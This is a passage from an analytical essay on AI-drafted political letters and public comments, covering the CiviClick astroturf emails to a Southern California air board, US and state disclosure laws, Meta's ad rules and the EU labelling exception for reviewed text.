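A letter cannot deceive in quite that way, because readers do not take it for a recording of an event. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment by Dempsey in which voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign material thought the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy. Campaigns therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, including in letters, even when their name is on the text.

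### Residents who say they never wrote

The name attached to a message can itself be deceptive. In June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution in much of Southern California considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances and received tens of thousands of emails opposing it. Government Technology, republishing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that a Washington company called CiviClick generated more than 20,000 of them. CiviClick describes its product as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, and Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. The board rejected the plan.

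Agency staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, and several said they had never written or authorised them, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). ("Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.) CiviClick denies that it sent any email without consent. The Sierra Club is an environmental group that campaigns against fossil fuels. The sample is also too small to show how many of the 20,000 people had agreed. The San Francisco Chronicle found a second case in the Bay Area, where a coalition had used a platform called Speak4 to email air-quality officials, and confirmed that at least ten of those emails were sent in people's names without their consent.

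No one can prove that the comments decided the vote. But most items on the Southern California agency's agenda attract fewer than ten, and the Los Angeles Times concluded that the flood of comments "almost certainly" influenced the board, as Canary Media reported.

Naming a responsible person does not help here, because the person officials would hold responsible is a victim. In Goffman's terms, the resident appears to be the principal, the person whose position the words express, but the actual principal is whoever hired the consultant. An official who wanted to question a comment's author would have 20,000 names and could not tell from them who had organised the campaign.

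Even when residents consent, officials need to know who organised the letters as well as who signed them to judge how much the letters mean. Campaigners have long printed postcards for supporters to sign, and officials could see from the identical wording that one organisation was behind them. A resident who clicks a button and sends whatever a model drafts has done almost no curation. But if the model words every letter differently, 20,000 supporters of one campaign look like 20,000 people who each thought about gas boilers on their own.

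In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 91 per cent of respondents thought it unethical to present fictional voters, with AI-generated faces and testimonials, as typical supporters without disclosure. With disclosure, 69 per cent still thought so, so most did not consider a label an adequate substitute for a real speaker.

### What the rules attach to

Some rules apply to the person who delivers or pays for a political message, and others apply to the use of AI. Rules about the person have a practical advantage, because nobody has to work out how a text was produced. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that the British government refused to ban such deepfakes partly because it knows of no reliable way to tell when AI has made something. AI use is at least as hard to detect in prose.

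American federal law belongs to the first kind. A political committee that sends more than 500 identical or "substantially similar" letters within 30 days must state who paid for them. Letters that differ only in the recipient's name or town count as substantially similar. It is less clear whether the rule covers thousands of letters that each make a different argument, which a model can now produce easily. A city council candidate would fall under state or local law, which commonly requires a similar notice. The notice would add almost nothing to the economist's letter, since she has signed it. Readers would still not learn that a model drafted it or that nobody had checked the statistic.

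State laws on AI in elections belong to the second kind. Gueorguieva and colleagues count twenty-six states that passed one between 2019 and 2025. The laws either prohibit deceptive AI content or require a label on it, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Nearly all target "materially deceptive" content, which generally means content that makes a real person appear to do or say something. Oregon's law, for example, compares the altered version of an image or recording with the original, but a letter drafted by a model has no original to compare it with. New York's definition does mention text, but only text that depicts something that did not happen. It might therefore cover a forged letter from the economist's opponent, but probably not her own letter, in which a real candidate states her real position and gets a number wrong.

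A bill that Representative Shontel Brown introduced in October 2026 would create a national label, but only for simulated or altered video and audio of candidates. Existing state laws have had little visible effect on the total amount of AI content. Federal candidates used slightly less of it where such a law applied, but state and local candidates did not, and Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that even the federal difference is not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Most consultants in the AAPC survey had heard of the state disclosure rules but had not changed how they work.

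Meta requires election advertisers to declare realistic images, video and audio that they have altered with AI, and keeps copies of the advertisements in a public archive, the Ad Library. If the economist paid to promote her letter on Facebook, she would have to identify who paid, but she would not have to mention the chatbot, because the letter is text. The archive would help more than a declaration, since her opponent could read the letter there even if Facebook never showed it to him.

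AI companies can refuse to draft the text. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its services for political campaigning, which on a plain reading includes asking ChatGPT for a letter to voters. Yet 74 per cent of the consultants in AAPC's survey used ChatGPT for work, and 14 candidates in Gueorguieva and colleagues' data had openly reported paying OpenAI. Some of them may have used it only for research or scheduling. A company can enforce such a policy by closing an account, but voters would not hear about it. The version of Microsoft Copilot that the House of Representatives bought is stricter and declines to criticise any party or politician, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But staff who want text attacking an opponent can use another chatbot that the House has approved.

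### The European exception in a campaign

The EU's labelling rule for text on matters of public interest applies when AI is used, but it requires no label if the text has been reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule does not limit editorial responsibility to the press, so a party or an individual candidate can also qualify for the exception by naming a responsible person and arranging a competent review.

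If the economist's city is in the EU, her letter seems to be covered for the same reasons as the newspaper commentary, and here the duty to label is clearly hers. She took responsibility by signing the letter, but she did not check the facts, so it needs a label. If she had looked for the study, failed to find it and deleted the sentence, she could have sent the rest without a label.

The exception fits a campaign less well than a newspaper. A newspaper editor loses little by deleting a contributor's doubtful statistic, but a campaign manager has a reason to keep the candidate's, and the rule does not require the reviewer to be independent. Defenders of the exception can answer that voters know a campaign letter is partisan and read it accordingly. Voters do read the letter's thesis that way, but they are less likely to discount a precise figure, because it appears to have a source.

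Hiring somebody else can also change who has the duty to label the text. If the landlords' association let its consultant decide whether to use a model, then under the European Commission's reasoning about advertising agencies, the consultant would have to label the letters and the association would not. Households would still see only the association's name.

Personalised letters may fall outside the rule, because it covers only published text. A letter that a model composed for a single household might not count as published, even if 39,999 other households received one too. A court might well look at the whole mailing instead, but the guidelines do not settle the question. If the economist offered voters a chatbot, a different part of the Act would require the system to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless that was obvious. The experiments on labels suggest that knowing this would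 not, alone, make voters much harder to persuade.

Gueorguieva and colleagues propose that campaigns itemise their spending on AI and that platforms share what they know about AI content with regulators and researchers. The economist might have nothing to itemise, because she could have used a free chatbot. For text, it would help more if every campaign and sponsor had to file each version of a letter in a public archive. Her rival could then search for the study behind the 23 per cent, and a reporter could compare the landlords' letter to pensioners with the one to large families. Public comments would still need a separate check, because the agency in California learned that something was wrong only by writing to the people whose names it had.
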